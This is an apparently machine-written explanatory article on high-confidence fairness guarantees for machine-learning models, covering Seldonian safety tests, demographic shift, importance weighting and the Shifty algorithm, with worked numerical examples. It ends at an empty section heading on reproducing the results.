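# High-confidence constraint guarantees when the population or the environment changes

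## What a safety test guarantees, and for which population

A machine-learning algorithm takes in data and returns a model, such as a rule that predicts students' grades from their entrance exams. Most algorithms look for the model with the smallest prediction error, but a model with a small error can still treat people in ways its users would reject. Users can therefore specify a constraint, such as a limit on how much the errors for men and women may differ. A high-confidence constraint guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm will not return a model that violates the constraint. The guarantee relies on a statistical test that uses data from one population, so it may not hold for the people the model is later used on.

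In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, da Silva and colleagues set out the design that the later work builds on. An artificial example shows why they thought accuracy was not enough. Job applicants belong to two equally large groups, whose true aptitudes average 1 and −1, and a résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise. The straight line that best fits such data predicts an aptitude of two-thirds of the score. It therefore rates the first group a third of a point too low on average and the second a third of a point too high, and more data does not close the gap. Three standard algorithms showed a similar bias on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students. They overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's, and the average errors for men and women differed by roughly 0.3 points on a four-point scale.

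Penalising the gap during training can reduce it, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. In the artificial case, a penalty weight of about 4.9 brought the average gap down to 0.1. Thomas and colleagues could find that weight only because they had generated the data themselves and could run a thousand trials, which a user with one data set cannot do.

### From constraint to release

Their alternative is to have the algorithm itself enforce the user's constraint. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies that constraint with the required probability. Their regression and classification algorithms do this in four steps.

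The user first specifies a constraint function g and a failure tolerance δ. The function assigns each model θ a number, and the model meets the constraint if g(θ) ≤ 0. UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the framework, gives the example of a user who wants the false negative rates (FN) of men and women to be within 0.1 of each other, so g(θ) = |FN(men) − FN(women)| − 0.1. The user doesn't need to know the value of g for any model. The tolerance δ, often 0.05, is the largest probability the user will accept of getting a model that violates the constraint.

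Next the algorithm splits the data. The regression algorithm of Thomas and colleagues uses 20% to choose a model and 80% to test it. The algorithm uses the smaller part to pick a single candidate, the most accurate of the models it predicts will pass the test. This prediction is deliberately conservative (one version doubles the statistical margin at this stage), because a candidate too close to the limit will often fail.

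The safety test is the last step. The algorithm uses the held-out data to compute an upper confidence bound on g(θ), a number that is at or above the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm releases the candidate. Otherwise, it returns No Solution Found.

The split matters because an algorithm that tries many models on the same records and keeps one that passes is partly selecting for models that pass by chance. Thomas and colleagues point out that with |Θ| models to choose from, the probability of ending up with an unsafe one can be as large as min(1, δ|Θ|), which is 1 for twenty models at δ = 0.05. The held-out records play no part in choosing the candidate, so the safety test applies to one fixed model.

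By convention, returning No Solution Found counts as safe, with g set to zero. An algorithm that never returned a model would therefore satisfy every constraint, so experiments in this field report both how often an algorithm returns a model and how often that model is bad. The convention suits cases where an existing way of deciding can stay in place, but Thomas and colleagues concede that it may not suit cases where somebody must make a new decision. It also complicates comparisons between methods. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) excludes the runs in which Shifty, a later algorithm of this type, returned No Solution Found, which were up to 5 of 10 at some settings. Averages over the remaining runs describe only the data sets on which Shifty returned a model.

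Write D for the data set and a(D) for whatever the algorithm returns. The guarantee is then

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Only D is random in this expression, since a given model either meets the constraint or does not. δ limits the share of possible data sets from which the algorithm would return a violating model. The guarantee can therefore hold even if every model the algorithm releases violates the constraint. This happens at δ = 0.05, for example, if every candidate the algorithm proposes is slightly unfair and the test wrongly passes 4% of them. The tolerance also covers only a single run. After k runs, the probability of at least one bad release can be as high as kδ, up to a maximum of one.

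Thomas and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, using five definitions of fairness and δ = 0.05, over 250 trials. Only the Seldonian classifiers, which use a safety test, reliably enforced all five definitions. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two established fairness methods without such a test, each produced unfair behaviour under at least one definition.

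### Two upper bounds and a worked test

Everything now hangs on the upper bound. Take a constraint of the form g(θ) = E[H] − τ, where H is something one can measure for each person, E[H] is its average over the population and τ is the limit. Let the held-out data supply n values of H with average H̄ and standard deviation s. The bound based on Student's t-test is

H̄ + t · s/√n,

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.65 for large n and δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality gives

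H̄ + b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where b is the width of the range in which H must lie. Subtracting τ from either one gives the bound on g.

Suppose a university wants to flag applicants who are likely to fail their first year. It requires that the model flag at most 20% of the women who would in fact pass. The held-out data contain 400 such women, and the candidate model flags 64 of them, or 16%. H is 1 for a woman whom the model flags and 0 otherwise, so s is 0.367 and b is 1. The t bound is 0.160 + 1.65 × 0.367/20 = 0.190, which is below 0.20, so the algorithm releases the model. The Hoeffding bound is 0.160 + √(3.00/800) = 0.221, which is above 0.20, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found. At the same flagging rate, releasing the model would require data on about 230 such women with the t bound and 937 with Hoeffding's inequality.

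Both bounds require independent observations from one distribution. Hoeffding's inequality further assumes only that H has a known finite range, and its margin is wide because it assumes so little. The t bound is exact only if the average of the observations follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true for large samples but may be badly wrong for small ones. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian.

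The approximation can fail in cases of concern, such as when a harm is rare. Suppose the limit on the harm's rate is 1%, the true rate is 2%, and the test uses 100 people. With probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 13%, the sample contains no harm. Then H̄ and s are both zero, so the t bound is zero and the unsafe model passes, even though δ is nominally 5%. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this failure, but its margin with 100 people is 0.12, so no model could pass against a 1% limit.

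A constraint on an absolute difference needs two bounds, one in each direction, each with half the tolerance, δ/2. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the design and split δ this way in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. Their algorithm releases an encoding of the data that other people can use to train models, and the test limits how unfair any model trained on it can be. The proof assumes that the test has found the most unfair model, but in practice they train an approximation to it.

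### Importance weights

Both bounds concern an average over the population that supplied the data. Importance weighting is the standard tool for estimating the average over a different population, or under a different decision rule, without new data. The importance weight w of an observation is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced the data. When w·H is averaged over the data distribution, the old probability cancels and the new one remains, which gives the target average of H.

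If 320 of the 400 women attended city schools and 80 attended rural ones, and the model flags 32 women in each group, the rates are 10% and 40%. If the target population is half city and half rural, each woman from a city school gets the weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each woman from a rural school gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.40 = 0.25, which is also the midpoint of 10% and 40%.

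The method requires that anything that can occur under the target had a positive probability in the data, which is called a support condition. If the university had collected records only from city schools, those women would have a weight of 0.5/1 and the weighted average would be 0.05. That is a fifth of the true figure, and an underestimate is the dangerous kind of error here. One visible sign of the problem would be that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1.

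The same kind of weight handles a change of decision rule, or policy. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) estimates the effects of a new classifier from records made under an old one. If the old classifier predicted repayment for an applicant with probability 0.2 and the new one would do so with probability 0.5, a record with that prediction gets the weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Under the support condition, the new classifier may make only predictions that the old one had some chance of making for the same applicant. A deterministic old classifier fails this condition wherever the new one departs from it.

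Weighting also costs precision. To see how much, assume that H has the same variance σ² whatever the weight, and divide the weighted sum by the sum of the weights. The variance of the resulting average is σ² · Σw²/(Σw)². An ordinary average of m observations has variance σ²/m, so the weighted sample is worth as much as

m = (Σw)²/Σw² = n · (E[w])²/E[w²]

unweighted ones, with E here the average over the sample. This is the effective sample size. In the example E[w] is 1 and E[w²] is 0.8 × 0.391 + 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.5625, so the 400 women count for 256. The formula is a rule of thumb, and here it flatters the data: flagged women are most common where the weights are large, and the simple weighted average turns out to be only as precise as one from 160 women drawn directly from the target. The Hoeffding bound suffers in another way. The values w·H now range up to 2.5, which multiplies its margin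 by 2.5.

### The source guarantee and the deployment guarantee

So far the university's test has relied on the assumption that next year's applicants resemble the old ones. This assumption enters through the constraint function g, which contains an average over some distribution of people. Thomas and colleagues take that average over the distribution that produced D. Their open questions include guarantees for data that differ from the training data.

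Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, made the distinction explicit. Let g be the constraint function for the source population, which supplied the data, and g′ the same constraint for the deployment distribution, the people whom the model meets in use. There are then two claims that one might make for an algorithm:

Source: Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

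Deployment: Pr( g′(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

In both, D is sampled from the source population, and δ accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. Using a smaller δ or a larger sample does not account for a difference between the populations.

The university's model shows that the source claim does not imply the deployment claim. Suppose that the true flagging rates are 10% and 40%, and that the algorithm always proposes this model. At the source the rate is 16%, so g = −0.04. The algorithm can never violate the constraint there, and the source claim is true for any δ. Now suppose that half of the relevant women in the next intake come from rural schools, with the rates within each type of school unchanged. The deployment rate is 25% and g′ = 0.05, so every release is a violation. A larger sample makes a violation more likely, because the model is more likely to pass the source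 test. A test on the weighted values would have stopped the release, because the t bound on the deployment rate is about 0.31, above the limit of 0.20.

Papers in this field use the same letters in conflicting ways. Here, δ means only the failure tolerance. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, δ is a threshold in an optimisation problem that trades fairness against accuracy, and many statisticians write α for the accepted error probability. S is the protected attribute, whose groups the constraint compares, and T is the shifting attribute, whose proportions change between the test data and deployment. Giguere and colleagues use S and T in this way, but Thomas and colleagues write T for the protected attribute, as do Weber and colleagues. In the university example, S is sex and T is the type of school.

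What can be done about the gap between g and g′ depends on how the two populations differ. The rural intake is an example of demographic shift, in which the proportions of T change but people with a given value of T do not. Anyone who knows the new proportions can compute the weights. Often, though, nobody knows what kind of change to expect. A new exam might alter what a given score means for every applicant, and there would be no target probabilities from which to form a ratio. Conditions may also drift over time. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since the data were collected, which is a difficult assumption when the constrained outcomes take years to observe. Finally, the decisions themselves may change the population. Thomas and colleagues describe a service that works badly for one group, whose members begin to leave. The next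 model is trained on data that includes fewer of them, and the bias against those who stay may grow.

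## When a change in group proportions breaks a constraint

The university's rural intake was an example of demographic shift. Write X for the features that a model uses, Y for the outcome that it predicts, p for the source distribution and p′ for the deployment distribution. Giguere and colleagues define demographic shift by two conditions:

p′(T) ≠ p(T)

p′(X, Y, S | T) = p(X, Y, S | T)

The equality is the premise of within-group stability. For the university, it means that next year's rural applicants have the same mix of exam scores, sexes and first-year results as the rural applicants in its records, and likewise for city applicants. Given the new share of applicants from each type of school, the premise determines the rest of the deployment distribution. The importance weights in the university example therefore took only two values, one for each type.

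### How it differs from other shifts

Other kinds of shift leave a different part of the distribution unchanged. Under covariate shift, the distribution of X changes but p(Y | X), the chance of each outcome given X, does not. If the university starts advertising in stronger schools, its applicants' average score rises, but those with a given score may still pass as often as before. Under label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes while p(X | Y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but the people who have it show the same symptoms. Concept shift is a change in p(Y | X). If first-year courses become harder, a score that used to go with a 70% chance of passing might now go with 60%.

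Demographic shift is a case of covariate shift if T is among the features, or if T adds nothing to the prediction of Y for someone who already has the features. Otherwise it can look like concept shift. The chance of an outcome given the features is an average over T,

p′(y | x) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) · p′(t | x),

and demographic shift changes the last factor. Suppose that, among applicants with a score of 60, those from city schools pass 50% of the time and those from rural schools 70%. If 80% of these applicants come from city schools, 54% of them pass. If only half do, 60% pass. Neither type of applicant has become more likely to pass, but anyone who looks only at the score will find that its relation to passing has changed.

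Demographic differences are easy to find, but they do not show which kind of shift has occurred. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a paper on evaluating predictions in new populations, uses records of more than 200,000 admissions to intensive care in the United States. It picks three target hospitals whose patients differ in age, race or ethnicity from those of a typical source hospital. One has younger patients and more African American patients. The paper classes all three hospitals as covariate-shifted. The demographics show that p(T) differs, but covariate shift also requires that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same outcomes in both places, which the demographics do not establish.

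### Constraints that move and constraints that do not

In the first case, the attribute whose proportions shift is the protected attribute. For example, the share of women changes, and the constraint compares women with men. Within-group stability means that the distribution of everything else stays the same among women and among men. Each group's approval and error rates therefore stay the same, so a guarantee about the difference between the groups' rates still holds in deployment.

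The overall rate does move. If a model approves a share r₀ of group 0 and r₁ of group 1, and group 1 makes up a share π of the population, the overall approval rate is

r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀).

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* gives an example with group rates r₀ = 0.8 and r₁ = 0.4. As π, group 1's share of the population, rises from 0 to 1, the overall rate falls linearly from 0.8 to 0.4, while the difference between the groups stays at 0.4. A cap on total approvals or on the overall error rate can therefore fail when π changes. So can a constraint that compares one group with the whole population. Group 1's rate is below the overall rate by 0.4(1 − π), which is 0.20 at π = 0.5 and 0.36 at π = 0.1. A limit of 0.25 on this gap would hold at π = 0.5 and fail at π = 0.1.

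When T is some other attribute, even a constraint that directly compares women with men can break. Suppose a lender requires the approval rates of women and men to differ by at most 0.05. Its model approves 60% of women in region a, 30% of women in region b, and 50% of men in both regions. Half the applicants in each region are women. In the test data, 20% of applicants come from region b, so the women's approval rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. This is 0.04 above the men's rate, so the model meets the constraint. In deployment, 60% of applicants come from region b, so the women's rate falls to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42. This is 0.08 below the men's rate, which breaks the constraint.

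If a share q of applicants comes from region b, the women's rate minus the men's is 0.1 − 0.3q. The model meets the constraint only if q is between one-sixth and one-half. Below one-sixth it favours women by too much, and above one-half it favours men by too much. The gap in the test data was small because two larger regional gaps, +0.1 and −0.2, happened to offset each other at the source proportions.

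Requiring equal treatment of women and men within each region is not enough to prevent this if the regions differ in their share of women. Suppose the model approves 70% of both women and men in region a and 30% of both in region b, and women make up 30% of applicants in a and 70% in b. When region b supplies 5% of applicants, the women's approval rate is about 0.656 and the men's 0.691, a difference of 0.035. When region b supplies half, the rates are 0.42 and 0.58. The model still treats women and men in the same region identically, but the difference grows because a larger share of the women now live where it approves fewer people.

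Both cases follow one rule. Under demographic shift, a rate among a set of people, such as women or women who would pass their first year, changes only if the mix of T among those people changes and the rate differs between values of T. Both conditions held for women who would pass, because their mix of city and rural schools changed and the university's model wrongly flagged 10% of those from city schools and 40% of those from rural ones.

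*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) puts the same question in terms of the model's inputs. Demographic parity requires protected groups to have equal approval rates, and the gap in those rates cannot change if the distribution of inputs within each protected group stays the same. Equalized odds requires the groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Its gap cannot change if the distribution of inputs stays the same among people who share both a protected group and an outcome. In the lender's case, the shift changes the regional mix among women, and with it the distribution of their inputs.

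### When an outcome becomes more common in one group

A disease may spread in one part of the population and not in another, or a recession may cause more defaults among some borrowers than among others. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study such changes in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. They assume that p(X | Y, S) stays the same while the prevalence of the outcome, p(Y = 1 | S), may change by a different amount in each protected group. Within-group stability fails if the shifting attribute T is S, because the chance of the outcome within a group changes, but it holds if T is the pair (S, Y).

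Asiaee and Aryan prove that equalized odds is invariant under this shift. The proof is short. A group's true positive rate depends only on the distribution of X among its members with Y = 1, and its false positive rate only on the distribution among those with Y = 0. The shift leaves both distributions alone. Approval rates are different, because each one mixes the two error-related rates in proportion to the prevalence π of the outcome in that group:

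approval rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR.

A change in a group's prevalence π changes its approval rate by TPR − FPR times as much. This factor is larger when the model separates the outcomes better. The change in prevalence also affects predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be right equally often in each group. The probability that a positive prediction is right equals π · TPR divided by the approval rate, and this probability is not linear in π.

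Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in two groups, and the prevalence is 0.3 in both. It gives positive predictions to 38% of each group, and 63% of those predictions are right. If the prevalence in one group rises to 0.5 while the true and false positive rates stay the same, the equalized-odds gap remains zero. But the model now gives positive predictions to 50% of that group, so the demographic-parity gap rises from 0 to 0.12. The share of positive predictions that are right also rises to 80% in that group, while it remains 63% in the other.

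Asiaee and Aryan also show that an informative classifier can satisfy exact demographic parity at two different sets of prevalences only if the change in prevalence multiplied by (TPR − FPR) happens to be the same in both groups. Changing the prevalence by the same factor in every group does not guarantee parity, although they remark elsewhere that it does. For example, if one group has a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.2 and a prevalence of 0.5, and the other has a TPR of 0.7, an FPR of 0.4 and a prevalence of one-third, both approval rates are 0.50. Raising each prevalence by a fifth changes the approval rates to 0.56 and 0.52.

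The impossibility result is less severe for the constraints in this field because they usually allow some difference between groups. In the example with TPR − FPR = 0.6, a limit of 0.05 on the gap still holds if one group's prevalence rises by up to about 8 percentage points. A user can calculate this margin in advance, as long as p(X | Y, S) is stable.

Asiaee and Aryan simulated shifts of different sizes and found that the equalized-odds gap stayed at about 0.03 while the demographic-parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. They built the shifts to satisfy their assumption, so these results confirm the algebra but are little evidence of how often real shifts have this form. They also tested a repair that estimates the new prevalences from unlabelled deployment data and resets each group's decision threshold. When the prevalences of two groups went from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3,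 the repair cut the demographic-parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020. Resetting the thresholds without the prevalence correction cut it almost as much, to 0.023. The full repair lowered accuracy by about 2% and raised the equalized-odds gap, which the shift had not widened, from 0.029 to about 0.15.

These formulas also help assess a claim by Luo and colleagues, whose constraint limits the demographic-parity gap of any model trained on their encodings. The constraint involves X and S but not Y, so they conclude that their guarantee can handle label shift and concept drift, and they leave changes in the features or the protected groups to future work. They are right when Y changes but the people and their features stay the same. For example, if a lender starts to count a loan as bad after 60 days of arrears instead of 90, the encoding and its worst-case gap don't change.

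Under label shift in the usual sense, p(X | Y) stays fixed and p(Y) changes. This generally changes p(X) too, and the gap can grow, as it did from 0 to 0.12 above. The guarantee covers changes in labels only when they do not change the joint distribution of X and S. It also covers one change that Luo and colleagues set aside. If only the share of each protected group changes and p(X | S) does not, the gap stays the same. Their training and test sets came from the same data, so their experiments do not test any of these changes. With δ = 0.1 and 20 training sets per setting, the encodings met the limit at least 90% of the time on three data sets.

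### Does within-group stability hold in real data?

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, and it is mostly unfavourable. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service in two American states. They then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on American test cases and 12.86 points on the Colombian ones. (The model counted as accurate if the right condition was among its top three.)

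The Colombian patients were somewhat older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. But the gap is the difference in accuracy between two age groups, so a change in the number of patients in each group cannot change it if patients of the same age are alike in both countries. Something other than the age mix must have differed.

To find out what differed between the two data sets, Schrouff and colleagues drew a diagram of which variables influence which others. For each variable, they weighted the data sets so that its assumed causes had the same distribution in both, then compared its average. On random splits of a single data set, this procedure gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. Between the countries, they found that three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency among patients of the same age and sex. The photographs also differed among patients of the same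 age, sex and diagnosis. For example, older women with one common condition had a median of three pictures per case in the American data and five in the Colombian data, although the Colombian figure comes from only 18 cases. These findings contradict both within-group stability with age and sex as T and Asiaee and Aryan's assumption.

For a second test, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a patient would stay for more than three days. They used the records of 17,641 patients in general intensive-care units, with 80% for training and the rest for tuning and testing. They then applied the model to 10,442 patients in cardiac units of the same hospital. The difference in accuracy between the sexes grew from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 points in the cardiac units. The largest difference between age groups was about 7 points in both, but the model was less accurate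 for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions in the general units to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. This cut the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units it widened the gap to 11.4 points and raised the measured violation of equalized odds from 0.05 to 0.16. A safety test on the general units would probably have passed the adjusted model.

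Changes over time raise the same problem. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1,739,666 operations on American veterans from 2013 to 2023. They trained models on the 2013 cases to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then compared the models' performance by race and sex every quarter. The differences between groups changed, both in the original models and in versions that they updated during the study period.

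The share of operations on women rose from 7.6% to 11.5% over the period, which is a change in group proportions. The readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. Women had lower rates than men throughout, so their rising share could explain part of the fall, but at most 0.4 of the 2 points. This limit assumes that no woman was readmitted in 2013, which would put the men's rate at 10.1%, so that 3.9 points more women would lower the overall rate by 0.4 points. At least 1.6 points must come from changes within the sexes. These figures are enough to reject within-group stability for outcomes when T is sex alone, although Davis and colleagues do not frame their study as a test of it.

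Data from American states support the same conclusion. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) describes a test of models trained on Californian records to predict who has public health coverage, then applied to records from eight states, including California. In the raw data, coverage rates are very close across the protected groups but differ widely between states. When r₀ and r₁ are almost equal, r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀) barely changes with π, so a different mix of those groups cannot explain the differences between states. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* reports a milder departure. Its method aims for a positive-prediction rate that does not depend on racial composition, but the rate still varied somewhat when a model trained on Californian income data was applied to 11 other states. The paper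 attributes this variation to shifts between real states that do not exactly follow the premise.

Within-group stability could still hold for some other choice of T. In the intensive-care data, patients of the same age and sex had different illnesses in the two kinds of unit. The reason for admission, which the model didn't have, probably caused most of the differences. When Schrouff and colleagues also held previous illnesses and treatments fixed, they found no significant difference in laboratory values and vital signs, or in the frequency of long stays. This suggests that a finer T would have come closer to satisfying the premise than age and sex did, but the evidence is weak because their test compares only averages and can miss differences in small samples.

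Adding a recorded variable to T can never break within-group stability where it already holds, and may restore it where it fails. But the user must then know more about the deployment population. For example, two sexes, four age bands and ten reasons for admission make 80 combinations. Each one that occurs in deployment must also occur in the source data, and someone must supply its share of the deployment population. If T included every recorded variable, within-group stability would hold trivially, but someone would have to supply the entire deployment distribution.

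## Testing a constraint when the new proportions are known

The lender's model met its constraint when 20% of applicants came from region b and broke it when 60% did. Suppose the lender knows before release that the share will be 60%, because it is about to open branches in region b, but has no records of the new applicants. Giguere and colleagues designed an algorithm called Shifty for this situation. It needs the source data, with T recorded for each person, and the proportions of T in deployment. Most of the earlier methods they review need a sample from the deployment distribution, and none gives a high-confidence guarantee for that distribution.

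Shifty keeps the design of Thomas and colleagues, with an even split of the data, but its safety test computes an upper bound on g′ instead of g. Candidate selection also uses the new proportions to estimate the candidate's error in deployment and to penalise models that seem likely to fail the test. The guarantee does not depend on how well candidate selection works, because Shifty releases a model only if it passes the safety test.

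### Deriving the weight

Many constraints concern an average over some of the people only. Write ξ for the event that picks them out, such as "the applicant is a woman", and let a prime mark quantities in deployment. The constraint function is then

g′(θ) = E[H′ | ξ′] − τ.

The lender has no observations of H′, so it has to express this average through the source data. The first step is to split it by region, or in general by the value of T:

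E[H′ | ξ′] = Σₜ E[H′ | ξ′, T′ = t] · Pr(T′ = t | ξ′).

By within-group stability, the average of H′ among women in region b equals the average of H among them in the source population, and likewise for region a:

E[H′ | ξ′] = Σₜ E[H | ξ, T = t] · Pr(T′ = t | ξ′).

Now multiply and divide each term by Pr(T = t | ξ), and define the weight

φ(t) = Pr(T′ = t | ξ′) / Pr(T = t | ξ).

The sum becomes

Σₜ E[H | ξ, T = t] · φ(t) · Pr(T = t | ξ) = E[φ(T) · H | ξ],

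which is an average over the source population. The mean of the weighted values φ(T)·H in the source data therefore estimates the deployment mean without bias.

One difficulty remains. The numerator of φ is region b's share of the women who will apply, but the lender knows only its share of all applicants. Bayes' rule gives the first from the second:

Pr(T′ = t | ξ′) = Pr(ξ | T = t) · Pr(T′ = t) / Σᵤ Pr(ξ | T = u) · Pr(T′ = u).

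Here Pr(ξ | T = t) is the share of women among applicants from region t. Within-group stability allows the lender to take it from the source data. With a little algebra the weight can also be written as

φ(t) = [Pr(T′ = t) / Pr(T = t)] · [Pr(ξ) / Pr(ξ′)],

so it is the plain ratio of the new share to the old one, times a factor that is the same for everybody.

In the lender's case, half the applicants in each region are women, so the common factor is 1. The weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for region a and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for region b. The model approves 60% of women in a and 30% in b. The weighted mean is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.42, which is the women's approval rate in deployment.

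The common factor matters when the regions differ in their share of women. If women made up 30% of applicants in region a and 70% in b, their share of all applicants would rise from 38% to 54%, and the factor would be 0.38/0.54 = 0.70. The correct weights, about 0.35 and 2.11, would give an approval rate for women in deployment of 0.37, while the plain ratios 0.5 and 3 would give 0.52.

### The weighted bound and its cost

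To test the candidate, Shifty computes φ(T)·H for each held-out person for whom ξ holds and applies the t bound to these weighted values. It releases the candidate if the resulting bound is at most τ.

Suppose the lender may refuse at most 55% of women. Its model refuses 40% of them in region a and 70% in region b, so the rate is 46% at the source and 58% in deployment. For a held-out sample of 400 women that matches the source rates exactly, the ordinary bound is 0.46 + 1.65 × 0.498/20 = 0.501, which is below 0.55, so the model passes. The weighted values have a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 1.00, so their bound is 0.663, which exceeds the limit, and Shifty returns No Solution Found.

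Weighting also makes it harder for a good model to pass. The average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2, so, as a rule of thumb, the effective sample size is half the number of women. But the weighted test can need more than twice as many women as the ordinary test. For a model that refuses 45% of women in both regions, the ordinary test needs about 68 women and the weighted one about 190. The rule of thumb assumes division by the sum of the weights, but Shifty's formula divides by the number of people, so chance variation in how many of the sampled women come from region b adds to the measured spread.

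### Constraints that combine several rates

Some constraints are not averages over people. The 80% rule, which comes from American employment law, requires the approval rate of each group to be at least 80% of the other's:

g(θ) = 0.8 − min{ r_women / r_men, r_men / r_women }.

This ratio can't be observed for a single applicant, so Shifty computes a weighted confidence interval for each rate. It divides δ among the intervals so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they all contain their true rates. It then evaluates the formula with interval arithmetic, which finds the range of each expression from the ranges of its parts. The upper end of the final range is the upper bound on g′.

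The lender's model approves 42% of women and 50% of men in deployment, a ratio of 0.84, so it satisfies the rule. With 10,000 women and 10,000 men in the held-out data, and δ = 0.05 divided equally among the four ends of the two confidence intervals, the approval rates lie roughly between 0.404 and 0.436 for women and between 0.481 and 0.519 for men. The lowest ratio these intervals allow is 0.404/0.519 = 0.78, so the model fails the test.

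Interval arithmetic allows the women's rate to be at its lowest while the men's is at its highest, a combination that is rare even if the two errors are independent. An approximate bound computed directly for the ratio would put the ratio at 0.801 or more, and the model would just pass. Interval arithmetic is even more conservative when the errors tend to go in the same direction, because they then partly cancel in the ratio. Giguere and colleagues point out that demographic shift can make the parts of a constraint strongly dependent. Ignoring this dependence leaves the bound valid but wider than necessary, so Shifty needs more data.

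### Experiments with a known shift

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty with the t bound on two data sets. The first was the Adult Census data, which describe 48,842 Americans in 1994. They used only the records of people listed as black or white. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with race as the protected attribute S and sex as the shifting attribute T. The second was the Brazilian university data, with the same prediction task that Thomas and colleagues had used. For these data, sex was S and race was T.

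The experiments with Shifty used an artificial shift. The full records served as the source population, and training sets were drawn from them at random. For deployment, the probability of each record was changed so that the groups had the new proportions, while records within each group stayed equally likely. This made it possible to compute g, g′ and the accuracy of any model exactly. It also guaranteed within-group stability, and Shifty was given the correct proportions. The experiments therefore test the statistics and the code, but not how well the premises fit real changes.

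There were five constraints. Two were demographic parity and the 80% rule, which the paper calls disparate impact. Equalized odds took the form of a limit on the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. The other two limit one of these gaps each: equal opportunity, as the paper defines it, the first, and predictive equality the second. (Many authors use these two names the other way round.)

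The comparison included Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints, Seldonian algorithms with the ordinary safety test, and RFLearn, a method for covariate shift that also works without deployment data. Some comparisons are uneven because Fairlearn was not designed to enforce disparate impact, and Fairness Constraints was not designed to enforce either disparate impact or demographic parity.

With δ = 0.05 and 25 trials per setting, Shifty's measured failure rate in deployment never exceeded 5%. Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn often returned models that violated the constraint, although Fairlearn consistently met the equal-opportunity limit on the census data. On the university data, Fairlearn and RFLearn had failure rates close to 5% for the other four constraints before the shift, but their rates frequently rose above 5% after it.

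Shifty usually returned a model, but on the university data it tended to return No Solution Found for equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive equality. Every baseline exceeded the 5% failure rate in these three settings. Giguere and colleagues conclude that the limits were too strict there. Strictness alone does not fully explain the result, because the limit for predictive equality was looser on the university data (0.05) than on the census data (0.025), where Shifty did find models.

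The size of the shift probably contributed. In the census data, one sex went from 32.4% of the population to 15%. Leaving aside the event ξ, the weights are 0.46 and 1.26, and 10,000 people give an effective sample size of about 8,800. In the university data, one racial group went from 0.6% to 30%, which gives its members a weight of 50 and reduces the effective sample size for 10,000 students to about 650. The three difficult constraints also involve error rates, so each part of the test can use only the students with a particular outcome.

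An algorithm with a true failure rate of 11% would get through 25 trials without a failure 5% of the time, so 25 trials without a failure in one setting are compatible with a rate of up to about 11%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 trials without a failure. The results from several settings combined are stronger evidence. Shifty had at most one failure in each of the five settings in the paper's appendix in which it usually returned a model. An algorithm with a failure rate of 11% would do this 21% of the time in one setting, but only 0.04% of the time in five independent settings.

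The small number of trials also makes the baselines' measured failure rates imprecise. Two failures in 25 trials is a rate of 8%, which is above the tolerance, but an algorithm with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would fail at least twice in 36% of such settings. A measured rate slightly above the tolerance in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a baseline fails too often.

Giguere and colleagues claim that Shifty's models lost no accuracy compared with models without a fairness guarantee, provided there was enough training data. In their appendix, however, they describe the loss in the census experiments as very small.

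### Two attempts to reproduce the results

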